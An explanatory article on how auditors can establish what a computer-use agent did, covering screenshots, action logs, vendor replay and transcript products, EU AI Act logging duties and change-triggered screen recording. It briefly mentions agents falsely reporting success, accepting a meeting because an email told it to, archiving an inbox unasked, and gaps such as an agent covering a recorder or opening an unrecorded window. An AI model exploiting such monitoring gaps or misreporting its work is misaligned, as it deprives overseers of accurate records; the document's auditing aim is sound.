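# Screen recordings as evidence of what a GUI agent did

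## What records a GUI agent can leave

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a graphical user interface (the windows, buttons and text on a display) and sending mouse, keyboard or touch input. Developers also call it a computer-use agent. Because it uses the same interface as a person, it can fill in forms, test websites and operate programs that software can't control any other way.

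When a run goes wrong, or a buyer wants to know whether it went right, an auditor has to establish what the agent did. The auditor may be a person, a program or another AI model. The fullest evidence is the agent's internal trace, a step-by-step record of its prompts, reasoning, actions and returned results. But many agents are closed products, so users and outside auditors cannot inspect their code, prompts or internal records. An auditor of a closed product works mostly from a screen recording, which is any time-ordered series of captured screen images, from continuous video to occasional screenshots. How much the recording can establish depends on what other records the run left, which in turn depends on how these agents work.

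### One step of the agent loop

Suppose a user with a mailbox open on the screen tells an agent to reply to Maria's email and accept the meeting she proposes. The software around the AI model, usually called the harness, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model generates text about what to do next (Maria's message is second in the list, so open it) and then a request for an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The harness turns the request into a real click, the mail program opens the message, and the harness takes the next screenshot. The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting another action, for instance with "I have replied to Maria and accepted the meeting", or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for desktop control by its Claude models, calls this cycle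 the agent loop.

Researchers write the same thing as a sequence. The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, a benchmark for AI models that grade such runs, define a run as

T = {q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

where q is the user's instruction, each o is one screenshot, each r is the model's reasoning and each a is an action. The internal trace contains all of it. A screen recording contains something close to the o's. The auditor has to infer the a's from changes between images, and the r's leave no direct mark on the display at all.

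The definition also treats each new screenshot as a function of the previous one and the action, oᵢ₊₁ = E(oᵢ, aᵢ), which is an idealisation. A mailbox changes when new mail arrives, whatever the agent does, and two screens that look identical can have different underlying states. On its own, a change between two screenshots is therefore weak evidence that the agent caused it.

Agents also don't always take a screenshot after every action. Claude can return several actions in one response, and the harness runs them in order. To answer Maria's email, Claude might click on the reply box, type the reply and then take a screenshot. The harness has to return an image for the screenshot, but a short text such as "OK" is enough for the click and the typing, so the agent's own series may contain no picture of the empty reply box. In its developer guide to computer use, OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6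 Astra model write a script, which lets one call combine many inputs with loops and conditions. The agent could then open an email, answer it and send the reply between two screenshots.

The images are often smaller than the display because models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so the harness shrinks each screenshot first. Anthropic's sample code allows at most 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A laptop screen of 1,512 by 982 pixels exceeds the second limit, so the code multiplies both sides by about 0.88 to get an image of 1,330 by 864. The model gives coordinates on the smaller image. If it requests a click at (640, 300), the harness has to divide by 0.88 and click at about (727, 341) on the real display. An auditor who plots the logged coordinates on a full-size recording without undoing the scaling will place the click about 40 pixels too high,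 possibly on a different message in a list.

Shrinking a screenshot also removes detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840 by 2,160 display, which becomes roughly 5 pixels wide at 1,280 by 720. Newer models accept larger images, and Claude can view one region at full resolution, but only if it requests a zoom action.

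### Four questions and the records that bear on them

Someone auditing the reply to Maria may ask four questions: what appeared on the screen, what input the agent issued, what changed in the world, and why the agent acted as it did. The answer to one doesn't necessarily settle the others. The screen can show a complete reply that nobody sent. The agent can click Send and the mail server can still reject the message. The agent can also write a correct reply for a bad reason, such as accepting the meeting because the email contained an instruction to accept everything.

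*NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a family of openly released GUI agents whose system summarises long runs so that the model can continue from the summary. The team instructs the summariser to keep issued actions, observed effects and unresolved claims of completion separate, because an export command is different evidence from an observed saved file.

| Record | What it would contain for the email | Question it bears on |
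|---|---|---|
| Final message | "I have replied to Maria and accepted the meeting" | None directly: it is a claim to check |
| Screen images | The inbox, Maria's message, the filled reply box, a "Message sent" notice | What appeared; input and change only by inference |
| Action log | Click at (640, 300), type "Thursday at 3 works for me", click Send, with times | What input the agent issued |
| Reasoning text | "Maria proposes Thursday at 3, so I will accept" | Why the agent acted, with reservations |
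| Page structure | Text, fields and buttons of the mail page, including parts outside the visible area | What the interface contained at that moment |
| System and network logs | Programs started, files written, a connection to the mail server | What changed on and beyond the machine |
| State left in the application | The message in the sent-mail folder, with recipient, text and time | What changed in the mailbox |

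The agent's final message is the easiest record to obtain and the weakest evidence of what the agent did. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking their results, and OpenAI tells developers to check the outcome instead of relying only on the model's final answer.

The action log is the best record of an agent's input, provided the auditor knows whether it lists requests or executed actions. OpenAI's interface marks a call "completed" when the model has finished writing it, before the harness carries it out. In Anthropic's, the harness should stop a group of actions at the first failure and mark the rest as not executed. If the click on Maria's reply box fails, a log of requests still contains the text of the reply, even though it never reached any field. If the agent writes scripts, the log may contain only the scripts, and the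 auditor then needs their output or a lower-level log to learn which branches ran.

Page structure comes in two common forms. The document object model (DOM) is the browser's tree of everything on a web page. The accessibility tree is a similar description that applications provide for screen readers and other assistive software. Either can contain information missing from the image, such as the address behind the display name "Maria". Some agents read page structure directly. NorthCUA's web agent receives DOM information alongside its screenshots, while its desktop agent works from screenshots alone, and the team keeps page snapshots as evidence only for the web runs. OpenAI also publishes an example in which the model fills in a visitor-badge form using only tools for reading the page's text, typing and clicking. An agent built this way can finish its task without taking a screenshot, so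 an auditor would have no images from the agent to request.

The application itself usually holds the strongest evidence of what changed in the world. Opening the sent-mail folder, for example, is an environment probe, a direct check of the resulting state. Each probe establishes only part of what happened. In the NorthCUA Team's example of a document export, the recorded action shows an attempt, a file check shows that a file exists, and only opening the file shows whether its contents are right. With Maria's email, a message in the sent folder shows that the mail program sent something, and reading it shows to whom and in what words, but neither shows whether she received it.

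A probe should also check for changes outside the task. The Youtu-Agent Team's human annotators counted a run as successful only if the final state matched the instruction and the agent had caused no harmful side effects, meaning unrequested changes that someone would have to undo. They did not penalize unnecessary clicks that did no harm. An agent that answers Maria correctly but archives the rest of the inbox fails by that standard, and an auditor who checks only the sent folder will miss the failure. Opening a mailbox can alter it, for instance by marking messages as read, so the NorthCUA Team preserve evidence of the final state before inspection begins and log the evaluator's operations separately from the agent's.

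The hardest question to answer is why the agent acted as it did. The only record that addresses this in words is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, and that text may not reflect what drove the action. Developers often don't have this text. Anthropic's models that support the current desktop tool omit it by default, and a developer who wants it has to switch on a summarised version. The prompts and images the model received also help, because they narrow down what the agent could have known.

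### The agent's own screenshots and an independent recording

An auditor may have two different kinds of screen images: the screenshots the agent took to do its work, or a recording the auditor made of the same display.

The agent's own screenshots and an independent recording differ first in timing. The agent's harness captures the screen when the model needs a new image. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click so that the interface can update. A notice that appears and disappears during that wait is missing from the agent's screenshots, while a video at 30 frames a second can have up to 15 frames of it. An independent recorder can run continuously or save an image only when the display changes. Unlike the agent's screenshots, however, a plain video doesn't mark where one action ended and the next began, so an auditor who also has an action log must align the two by their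 clocks.

A recording can also differ from what the agent saw in resolution and coverage. The recorder can keep the full display at its native size, while the agent may have had a shrunken copy or only the part of a browser window that shows the page. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside that area, so the agent seems to fail at an easy task because it cannot see the menu it needs. A recording of the whole desktop would include the menu, and the failure would look inexplicable from the recording alone.

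The agent's own screenshot is better evidence of what the model had to go on than a sharper independent recording, which is better for establishing what was on the display. Suppose Maria proposed 8 o'clock and the agent accepted 3. The 8 is legible in the auditor's recording, which suggests that the agent ignored it. But the digit may have been a smudge in the small image the model received.

"The agent's own screenshots" can refer to more than one set of images. Long runs accumulate more screenshots than a model can conveniently take in, so harnesses drop old ones. One scheme that Anthropic tested keeps the three newest screenshots and replaces older ones with a text placeholder, 25 at a time. For its latest models, the company advises against such pruning because it invalidates later parts of the model's stored reasoning. The NorthCUA Team keep a complete execution record separate from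 the context they give the model. In that context, they annotate older images with a marker where the agent clicked, a path where it dragged, and a badge with the text it typed. These marks help the model and would help an auditor, but they never appeared on the display. Anyone who receives a folder of agent screenshots should ask whether they are the raw captures or the model's inputs, and whether the set is complete.

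Who controls the records may matter more than any of this. Whoever runs the harness decides what it captures, how long to keep the files and who can see them. If the vendor of the audited product runs it, the auditor depends on that vendor for evidence. With an independent recording, the auditor makes those decisions and can show when the file was made and that nobody has edited it since.

### Agents on the auditor's machine and in the vendor's cloud

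Whether an auditor can make an independent recording depends on where the screen is. The model almost always runs in a data centre, but the screen it operates can be on the auditor's computer, on a machine the vendor runs, or on one rented from a third company.

When an agent runs locally, the auditor controls the display and can record it. OpenAI requires Mac users who let ChatGPT operate their computer to grant it the system's Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, and the auditor can grant Screen Recording to a separate recorder. The auditor can also collect system logs, network logs and files on the disk, but may not have access to the agent's internal trace. Anthropic states that a session's screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard inputs stay in the environment of the developer who uses its tool, but that developer may be a software company that has built a closed product on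 Claude, with the auditor as its customer. An agent that controls the desktop can also close or cover a recorder running on it. Running the agent in a virtual machine and recording that machine's display from outside avoids this problem.

An auditor has no direct access to the computer a hosted agent works on. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes how that product, which OpenAI has since discontinued, used a hosted "virtual computer" separate from the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, its successor for browser tasks also operates websites in a remote browser. The auditor can still record their own monitor, but the recording shows the agent's work only as the vendor transmits it, at the frame rate and in the window the vendor chooses. Some hosts transmit a good deal. Google Cloud's *Computer Use* sandboxes, for example, support a live view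 of the remote desktop. Others deliberately leave gaps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the system stopped taking screenshots when a user took over the browser to type a password, which protected the password but left no images of that part of the session.

When different parties run the session and the desktop, the records are split between them. Under OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI manages the session and condenses its history, while the customer chooses where the agent's actions run. A customer who uses their own machine has the screen and the system logs. If the customer rents the desktop from a third company, that company has its own data policy and may hold the only system logs.

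An auditor can still check some actions directly when the agent's browser is hosted. For example, if the agent sent Maria's reply, an auditor with access to the user's email account can read it in the sent folder.

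## What commercial products let outsiders see

Papers on testing finished agents, including the one on the SpecOps testing framework, often start from the claim that the screen is the only record outsiders have of a closed product's behaviour. Vendors' help pages and administrator guides allow a first check of this claim, because they list the records that customers can open, export and keep. They can't prove that a feature worked on a particular run, and they may not cover what the vendor stores for its own use.

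Outsiders differ widely in what they can access. Suppose Maria emails a company to arrange a meeting, and the company's agent accepts the wrong time. The employee who instructed the agent may be able to scroll back through the session, and the owner of the company's account may be able to download a transcript. Maria and any auditor she hires have only the email.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that mainly operate browsers, phones or desktops, and 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using public information and correspondence with developers. They tried out interfaces where they could but did not test behaviour. "None found" means that they found no public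 information, not that they confirmed a feature was absent. The Index therefore measures disclosure, and an excellent log would not appear in it if the developer had never described the log in public. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries.

Its best-known figure is that 135 of the 240 safety fields (eight for each agent) had no public information. Browser agents were slightly worse than average, with 24 of 40 fields empty. These fields cover matters such as safety evaluations, guardrails and outside testing. The figure is poor evidence for the claim about the screen, because a vendor can publish nothing about its safety tests and still give customers a full log of every run.

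In their findings on autonomy and control, Staufer and colleagues report that 10 of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Another 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Some of those 12 may still keep a record of actions, since usage monitoring can mean a running count of messages or costs, and the paper doesn't present the three groups as a complete division of the sample. The team could not tell from public information whether customers of many enterprise agents can monitor individual runs. The safest reading is that at least a third of the agents leave a detailed trace that someone outside the vendor can read.

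That third is out of all 30 agents, many of which do little work on a screen. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms act by updating customer records through software connections, and four agents work by editing files and running terminal commands. A recording of the display could miss most of what they do. All five browser agents click, type and navigate, but the paper does not break down the trace figures by category, so readers can't tell how many of those five leave a good trace.

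The Index also reports that five of the 30 agents have some form of live oversight, such as a "watch mode" for critical actions. Users of two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, cannot easily step in until the task ends. On six enterprise platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent with no person involved. Nobody is watching a screen in those cases, and a recording exists only if someone arranged it beforehand.

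Websites that an agent visits also hold records, but most would struggle to identify the agent's traffic. Only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses, and 6 present themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI has since retired, was the only one that signed its web requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from. Staufer and colleagues argue that without such signatures it is much harder to prove what an agent did.

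### Six products and their documented records

Products in this market don't last long, so any statement about what a product discloses needs a date. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, the replacement for ChatGPT agent, on 9 July 2026, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (2026). It planned to close Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, on 9 August 2026, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026).

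The table below draws on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Microsoft's *Monitor computer use*, AWS's *Browser session recording*, Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, and related pages from the same vendors. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and Claude in Chrome is its browser extension. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building business agents. AgentCore Browser is a hosted browser that developers rent from Amazon for their own agents. Warp sells a programming environment whose agents can test software by operating it. "Not specified" means that the vendor's page doesn't address the point, not that the feature is missing.

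| Product, plan and date | Live view | Stored images | Exportable action log | Reasoning | Who has access | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, Plus and Pro (July 2025 to 2026, retired) | Yes, and the user could take over | Screenshots in the chat history | Not specified | Not specified | The user; authorised OpenAI staff and contractors | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days |
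| ChatGPT agent, Enterprise and Edu (to 2026, retired) | As above | As above | Conversations, without individual actions | Left out of the log | The user; the workspace for its log | The organisation's own retention policy |
| Claude in Chrome, Pro and Max (October 2026) | Runs in the user's own browser | Not specified | No access to compliance transcripts | Not specified | The user | In the user's history; period not specified |
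| Cowork and Claude in Chrome, Enterprise (October 2026) | Browser runs on the user's machine | Placeholders instead of images | Prompts, answers, tool calls and text results | Never included | Holders of a compliance key | Local sessions: 6 years by default. Cloud sessions: no default period |
| Copilot Studio computer use, business (late 2026) | Activity feed | Replay from screenshots | Action types, coordinates and times | Messages stored with the screenshots | The agent's owner; optional copy to an audit service | 7 days by default, up to indefinitely |
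| AgentCore Browser, developers (late 2026) | Yes, with control | Session replay, if set up | Actions, page structure, console and network events | Depends on the customer's own agent | The developer who rents the browser | As long as the developer keeps the files |
| Warp, developers (late 2026) | Not specified | Edited video, at most 10 minutes | Run transcript; actions marked in the video | Not specified | The user; readers of a code change that includes the video | Not specified |

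Of these, the business version of ChatGPT agent fitted the claim best. OpenAI gave Enterprise and Edu customers logs through a Compliance API, which a company's auditors can use to retrieve records. The logs contained the conversation but left out individual agent actions, including use of the virtual computer, requests to connected apps and chain of thought. A compliance officer could therefore read an employee's request and the agent's final message, but couldn't use the log to check whether that message was accurate. The screenshots were in the employee's own chat and were lost if the employee deleted it.

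OpenAI promises more in its newer documents, but in general terms. Its *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that companies set up inside ChatGPT, offers Enterprise and Edu customers "supported logs and metadata" for audits. The overview doesn't specify whether these include each click, so a buyer would have to ask. According to Quick Online Tips, ChatGPT Work can run in the cloud or on the user's computer, and only a local run gives an auditor direct access to the display.

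### Transcripts without pictures

Anthropic expanded the agent records available to customers within months. In a copy of *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* archived in March 2026, Anthropic warned that Cowork activity did not reach audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and told customers who needed audit trails not to use it for regulated work. An auditor of Cowork then had good reason to treat the screen as the main record. Anthropic later announced a beta of server-hosted transcripts for Enterprise customers in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. By October 2026, the Compliance API also returned sessions from Claude in Chrome.

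A transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's answers, its tool calls and the text of the results. It never includes the reasoning blocks or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and a placeholder replaces every image. For the reply to Maria, an auditor might read that the agent requested a click at (640, 300) and typed "Thursday at 3 works for me", but couldn't see what was under the click. If the agent read the mail page as text instead, the transcript would include that text, cut to 10,000 bytes by default or about a megabyte on request. This is nearly the reverse of the situation in the claim, because the auditor has the action log but would need a separate recording to see the screen.

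Anthropic assembles local transcripts on its own servers from the requests that reach its models, and cautions that they cover the exchange with Claude, not events on the user's machine. All messages reconstructed from one request have the same timestamp, so an auditor cannot use the timestamps to match separate clicks to a screen recording. If the user cancels while the model is answering, the transcript omits that answer, even though part of it may already have appeared on the screen. If the user's software supplies earlier assistant messages that Anthropic cannot match to an answer it captured, those messages are flagged as having unverified authorship.

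The company also has to arrange this in advance, because sessions that ended before capture began never appear in the list. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, only the account's Primary Owner can switch the interface on for an Enterprise organisation. Other owners can create access keys for their own organisation, and ordinary administrators don't see the settings page. Customers who have turned on the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, get transcripts of local sessions from Cowork and Claude Code for only 30 days, and none from Claude in Chrome.

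Customers on the Team plan, which sits between the consumer and Enterprise plans, can instead collect a stream of events in OpenTelemetry format, a common standard for monitoring software. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* describes the stream as covering tool calls, file access and the user's approval decisions. The customer stores the stream and decides how long to keep it. But no data flows until an administrator sets up somewhere to receive it, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, and the company says the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes. Enterprise customers who ask for "the audit log" may also get less than they expect, because the export described under that name in Anthropic's *Compliance API* is a spreadsheet of organisation events with no chat or file content.

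Consumer plans include none of these services for auditors. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic tells users that these sessions are saved to their history and can be reopened on other devices. An auditor hired by a consumer can ask to see that history on the user's account, with the user's cooperation.

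### Replays that the vendor supplies

Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio describes records close to what an auditor would ask for. A replay steps through screenshots of the run, and an activity record lists action types, coordinates, timestamps and the user context. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* says the replay and logs show exactly what the agent saw and did. It gives the example of a run that produced an unexpected update, where the customer has to find out whether the agent misread the interface, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. Screenshots with coordinates would often distinguish the first two cases, but "exactly" is too strong because a series of screenshots can miss a short-lived notice.

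How much of this is kept depends on the customer's settings. Customers can choose to log all data, data without screenshots, or a minimal record. Microsoft keeps logs for seven days by default, so if an agent sends a wrong invoice on the 1st and the complaint arrives on the 10th, the replay will have been deleted unless someone extended that period. Customers can also send logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, but have to turn that on separately. Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* states that only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages, so the evidence is available only to the person whose agent is being examined.

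AgentCore Browser gives its customers more than a screen recording. AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* lists tabs for the actions taken, the page's structure, error messages, browser commands and network requests with their response codes. If the agent clicked a button and nothing visible happened, the network tab may show that the website rejected the request. The files go to the customer's own storage when the session ends, so the customer controls them afterwards.

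These replays also have gaps. AWS's *Browser tool* describes session recording as a feature of a custom browser that the developer creates, in contrast to the ready-made one for quick setup. AWS also warns that replay doesn't work in new windows or contexts opened by the automation code, because it relies on a browser extension that runs only in the default context. An agent that opens a second window can therefore keep working unrecorded. AWS's customer here is the developer, so a company that buys a finished agent from that developer sees only what the developer passes on.

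Warp's recordings differ most from a plain video. The agent starts and stops the capture inside an isolated machine. Warp's software removes stretches when the agent was planning, waiting for the network or idle, and draws ripples where the agent clicked and trails where it dragged. Typed text appears only as a "typing…" label, to avoid leaking sensitive input. The edited video is convenient for a programmer who wants to see that a new button works, and Warp calls it concrete proof of the result.

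For an audit, such a video is better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. If a dialog box visibly closes after a click, the video is good evidence that it closed. But an error message that appeared briefly while the agent was waiting may have been cut, and an auditor can't tell from the shortened video how long anything took. Warp tracks successful interactions to decide which stretches to keep, so failed attempts may also be missing. It also discards the whole recording if someone cancels the conversation during capture, and people may well cancel a run because the agent is doing something wrong.

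### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Vendors choose to provide the records described so far. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will make some logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The article sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use. For other systems it doesn't prescribe screenshots, a list of clicks or a record of the model's reasoning. A timestamped log of tool calls might satisfy it but would leave an auditor without any picture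 of the interface.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a vendor hosts an agent and never hands over the action log, the customer doesn't have to keep it, and Article 26(6) gives the customer no right to demand it. The duty does apply where the customer controls the retention setting, so a company that used Copilot Studio for a high-risk purpose and left the seven-day default in place would fall well short of six months.

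Other articles help a little. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, which gives a customer some basis for asking for them. Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain logs that the provider controls. Neither article gives an independent auditor, or a person affected by what the agent did, general access to the logs.

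Most office use of a GUI agent falls outside these rules, because the classification depends on purpose. An agent that answers Maria's email is not high-risk for that reason alone, but it may be if an employer uses it to filter job applications or a bank uses it to assess people's creditworthiness. Annex III of the Act lists these uses and others in areas such as education, public benefits, policing and migration. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery.

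The vendor of a general-purpose agent may never have intended it for recruitment. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, including the logging duty in Article 12. But a customer can't add logging inside a closed product. They could record the screen and the machine around the product, choose a product with better logs, or not use the agent for recruitment.

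None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026) and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, an auditor in Europe depends on contracts and on what the vendor chooses to provide.

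### Where the claim holds

The claim that the screen is the only record best fits consumers and the auditors who work for them. They can review a session in the product, but compliance transcripts and event streams come only with business plans. The claim also fitted compliance officers at companies that used ChatGPT agent, and at companies that used Cowork in early 2026 unless they had set up the event stream. People outside the account, like Maria, have even less evidence than the claim suggests, because they never had access to the screen either.

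Several current products give business customers records of what an agent did. Copilot Studio can provide screenshots and actions together, AgentCore Browser adds page structure and network traffic, and Claude's Enterprise transcripts contain actions without images. A customer's own screen recording adds independent evidence, because the vendor's software produced all the other records of the session and, in Warp's case, edited them. It can also cover a run for which the vendor's logging was off, if someone had started the recorder.

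## How to record the screen when it changes

A video of a one-hour run at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. Most of them repeat the frame before, because a GUI agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's next answer. Taking a screenshot every few seconds makes a shorter record but can miss an important notice. With change-triggered capture, the recorder monitors the display continuously but saves an image only when the display differs enough from the last saved image. The SpecOps testing framework uses this method on finished products, and any auditor with access to the agent's display can use it too.

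### The recording procedure

The recorder looks at the display several times a second and follows five rules:

1. Save the first frame with its time.
2. Compare each new frame with the last saved frame, ignoring masked areas such as the clock.
3. If the changed share of the remaining pixels passes a threshold, save the new frame immediately.
4. Once the display has stopped changing for about a third of a second, save it again if it differs from the last saved frame.
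5. If 30 seconds pass without a save, save a frame anyway.

Let F be the new frame, S the last saved frame and U the set of unmasked pixels. A pixel p counts as changed if its colour differs between the two frames by more than a tolerance τ. The changed share is

c = |{p ∈ U : |F(p) − S(p)| > τ}| / |U|

and the recorder saves F when c is greater than the threshold θ. On a direct capture, τ can be zero. A compressed video stream needs a higher value, because compression alters colours slightly even when nothing on the screen has changed.

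The recorder must compare each frame with the last saved frame because small changes can add up. Suppose the agent types "Thursday at 3 works for me" into a reply box of 300 by 100 pixels, and each letter changes about 30 pixels, or 0.1% of the box. With a threshold of 1%, a recorder that compares each frame of the box with the previous one measures a change of 0.1% at every letter and never saves an image. Compared with the last saved frame, the changes accumulate, and the recorder saves an image at the eleventh letter. Similarly, when a panel fades slowly from white to grey, each step may be smaller than τ, but the difference from the last saved frame keeps growing.

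Rule 4 does need the previous frame, since the recorder can only detect that the display has stopped moving by comparing successive frames. The image from rule 3 shows the start of a change, such as an error message, and the image from rule 4 shows the result. Without rule 4, the record of a mailbox that loads in pieces might show only a half-empty list. Some displays never stop moving, so the recorder also needs a maximum wait and a limit on saves per second.

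docs.rs' *framewatch* describes an open-source recorder built on a similar idea. It watches one window on a Windows computer. It saves an image when the window settles or a busy indicator stops, and takes occasional samples of areas that the user marks as volatile, such as a progress percentage. A text timeline covers what happened in between. In the documentation's example, a spinner turns for 3.63 seconds while a program runs some tests, and framewatch reduces 71 frames of animation to one line. It saves the window with the test results 350 milliseconds after the spinner stops. The developer counts two images in place of about 75 screenshots, though the sample log names three, and docs.rs gives no figures for how many changes the program misses.

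Because framewatch is meant to give an AI coding agent a short account of events, it favours final states. Its sample log has no image of the spinner starting, and framewatch would probably also miss an error message that appeared while the window was changing and vanished before it settled. An auditor wants to see that message, which is why it helps to save an image immediately as well as after the display settles.

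Without rule 5, a ten-minute gap between images could mean that the screen stayed the same or that the recorder crashed. Saving a frame every 30 seconds lets a reader tell which happened and adds at most 120 images an hour.

Masks should affect only the comparison, so that the saved image still shows the whole display. They should also be small, because notifications on a full desktop often appear close to the clock, and a large mask over the clock would hide them from the comparison. To exclude a clock, the sample settings for framewatch ignore a strip at the top right of the window that is 8% of its width and 3% of its height.

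The recorder can ignore the mouse pointer when it checks for changes, so that it doesn't save an image every time the mouse moves. It can still draw the pointer in the saved images to give the auditor a good clue to where the agent clicked. It can also write the pointer's position to a log.

### Small changes on a large screen

If a recorder saves a frame only when at least 1% of the screen changes, an agent could tick "Delete the original messages" without triggering a save. A 1920 by 1080 display has 2,073,600 pixels, so 20,736 of them must change to reach the threshold, the area of a square 144 pixels on each side. A 16 by 16 checkbox has 256 pixels, which is only 0.012% of the screen even if all of them change.

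A much lower threshold for the whole screen, such as 0.01%, or 207 pixels, would catch the checkbox, but small unrelated changes across the screen could also add up to more than that. If compression noise pushes one pixel in 5,000 past the tolerance, 415 pixels count as changed, and the recorder would save every frame it checks.

Dividing the screen into tiles avoids this. A tile of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, and the same noise affects less than one of them on average. A changed checkbox that lies inside one tile fills 6.25% of it. In the worst case, the checkbox lies where four tiles meet, with 64 of its pixels in each, and still fills 1.56% of each tile. A recorder that saves when more than 1% of any tile (about 41 pixels) has changed will therefore catch the checkbox wherever it is.

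The same threshold filters out a blinking text cursor, or caret. A 2-by-16-pixel caret covers 32 pixels, at most 0.78% of a full tile. Tiles in the bottom row are only 56 pixels high because 1,080 isn't a multiple of 64, but the caret still covers at most 0.89% of one.

Real checkboxes are harder to catch than this one. Many programs draw a thin tick inside a box that otherwise stays the same, and the tick may change only about 30 pixels, roughly as many as the caret. No pixel threshold can then catch the tick and ignore the caret. Smaller tiles don't help because they raise both percentages together. The recorder can instead use a lower threshold and ignore places that switch back and forth at a regular rate, as a caret does. It can also save an image after every click if it has access to the agent's input.

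The right settings depend on the program under audit, so the auditor should test them before the run. In a few minutes, the auditor can tick a box, type one letter and trigger a brief notification by hand, then check whether the recorder saved an image of each.

### Short notices and the choice of method

Suppose the mail program shows "Message not sent" for 0.4 seconds and the recorder takes a screenshot every 2 seconds, a method called polling. The chance that a screenshot captures the notice is 0.4 / 2, or 20%. If the run produces three such notices at unrelated times, the chance that the recorder misses all three is 0.8³, or 51%. The recorder is sure to capture a notice only if the interval between screenshots is no longer than the time the notice stays on screen.

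The 20% figure applies only when the timing of the notice is unrelated to the timing of the screenshot, which isn't true of the agent's own screenshots. If the harness takes them at a fixed delay after each click, it will always miss a notice that appears immediately and vanishes within that delay.

Like polling, change-triggered capture has to check the display often enough to catch brief changes. A recorder that checks ten times a second captures the notice in about four checks, but one that checks every 2 seconds has only a 20% chance of catching it. Change-triggered capture saves fewer images than polling at the same rate, but it requires just as many checks.

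The other common method is input-triggered capture, in which the recorder saves an image just before and shortly after each click or keystroke. This requires access to the input. The table compares the four methods over an hour in which the screen changes 300 times and the agent issues 300 inputs.

| Method | What it can miss | Images in the hour | Searching afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video, 30 frames a second | Events between frames; fine detail lost to compression | 108,000 frames | Slow without an index of changes |
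| Polling every 2 seconds | Most events much shorter than 2 seconds | 1,800 | Simple by time, but many images are duplicates |
| Change-triggered | Changes below the threshold, under a mask or between two looks | About 600, plus up to 120 periodic frames | Each image usually marks a change |
| Input-triggered | Changes with no input, such as new mail, and delayed effects | About 600 | Images line up with the input log |

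A recording with fewer images can still take more space. If a screenshot takes half a megabyte, polling produces 900 megabytes in the hour and change-triggered capture up to 360. A video at 1 megabit a second takes 450 megabytes, half as much as polling, because a video encoder stores mostly the differences between frames. The encoding can blur small text, however. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate that full screenshots for a thousand recorded steps take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, while text records of the same steps take about half a megabyte.

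For most single runs, the auditor can keep the video and use change detection to index it afterwards. If the threshold turns out to be too high, the auditor can lower it and run the detection again. That isn't possible if a live recorder has already discarded the frames, and, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, nobody can go back and take a screenshot of an interface that has since changed. Keeping only change-triggered captures makes more sense when runs last for days or when an auditor has to monitor many machines.

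### What operating systems report about changes

Operating systems already track which areas of the screen they redraw, because remote-desktop programs and screen magnifiers need this information. A recorder can use it too, instead of searching every frame from scratch.

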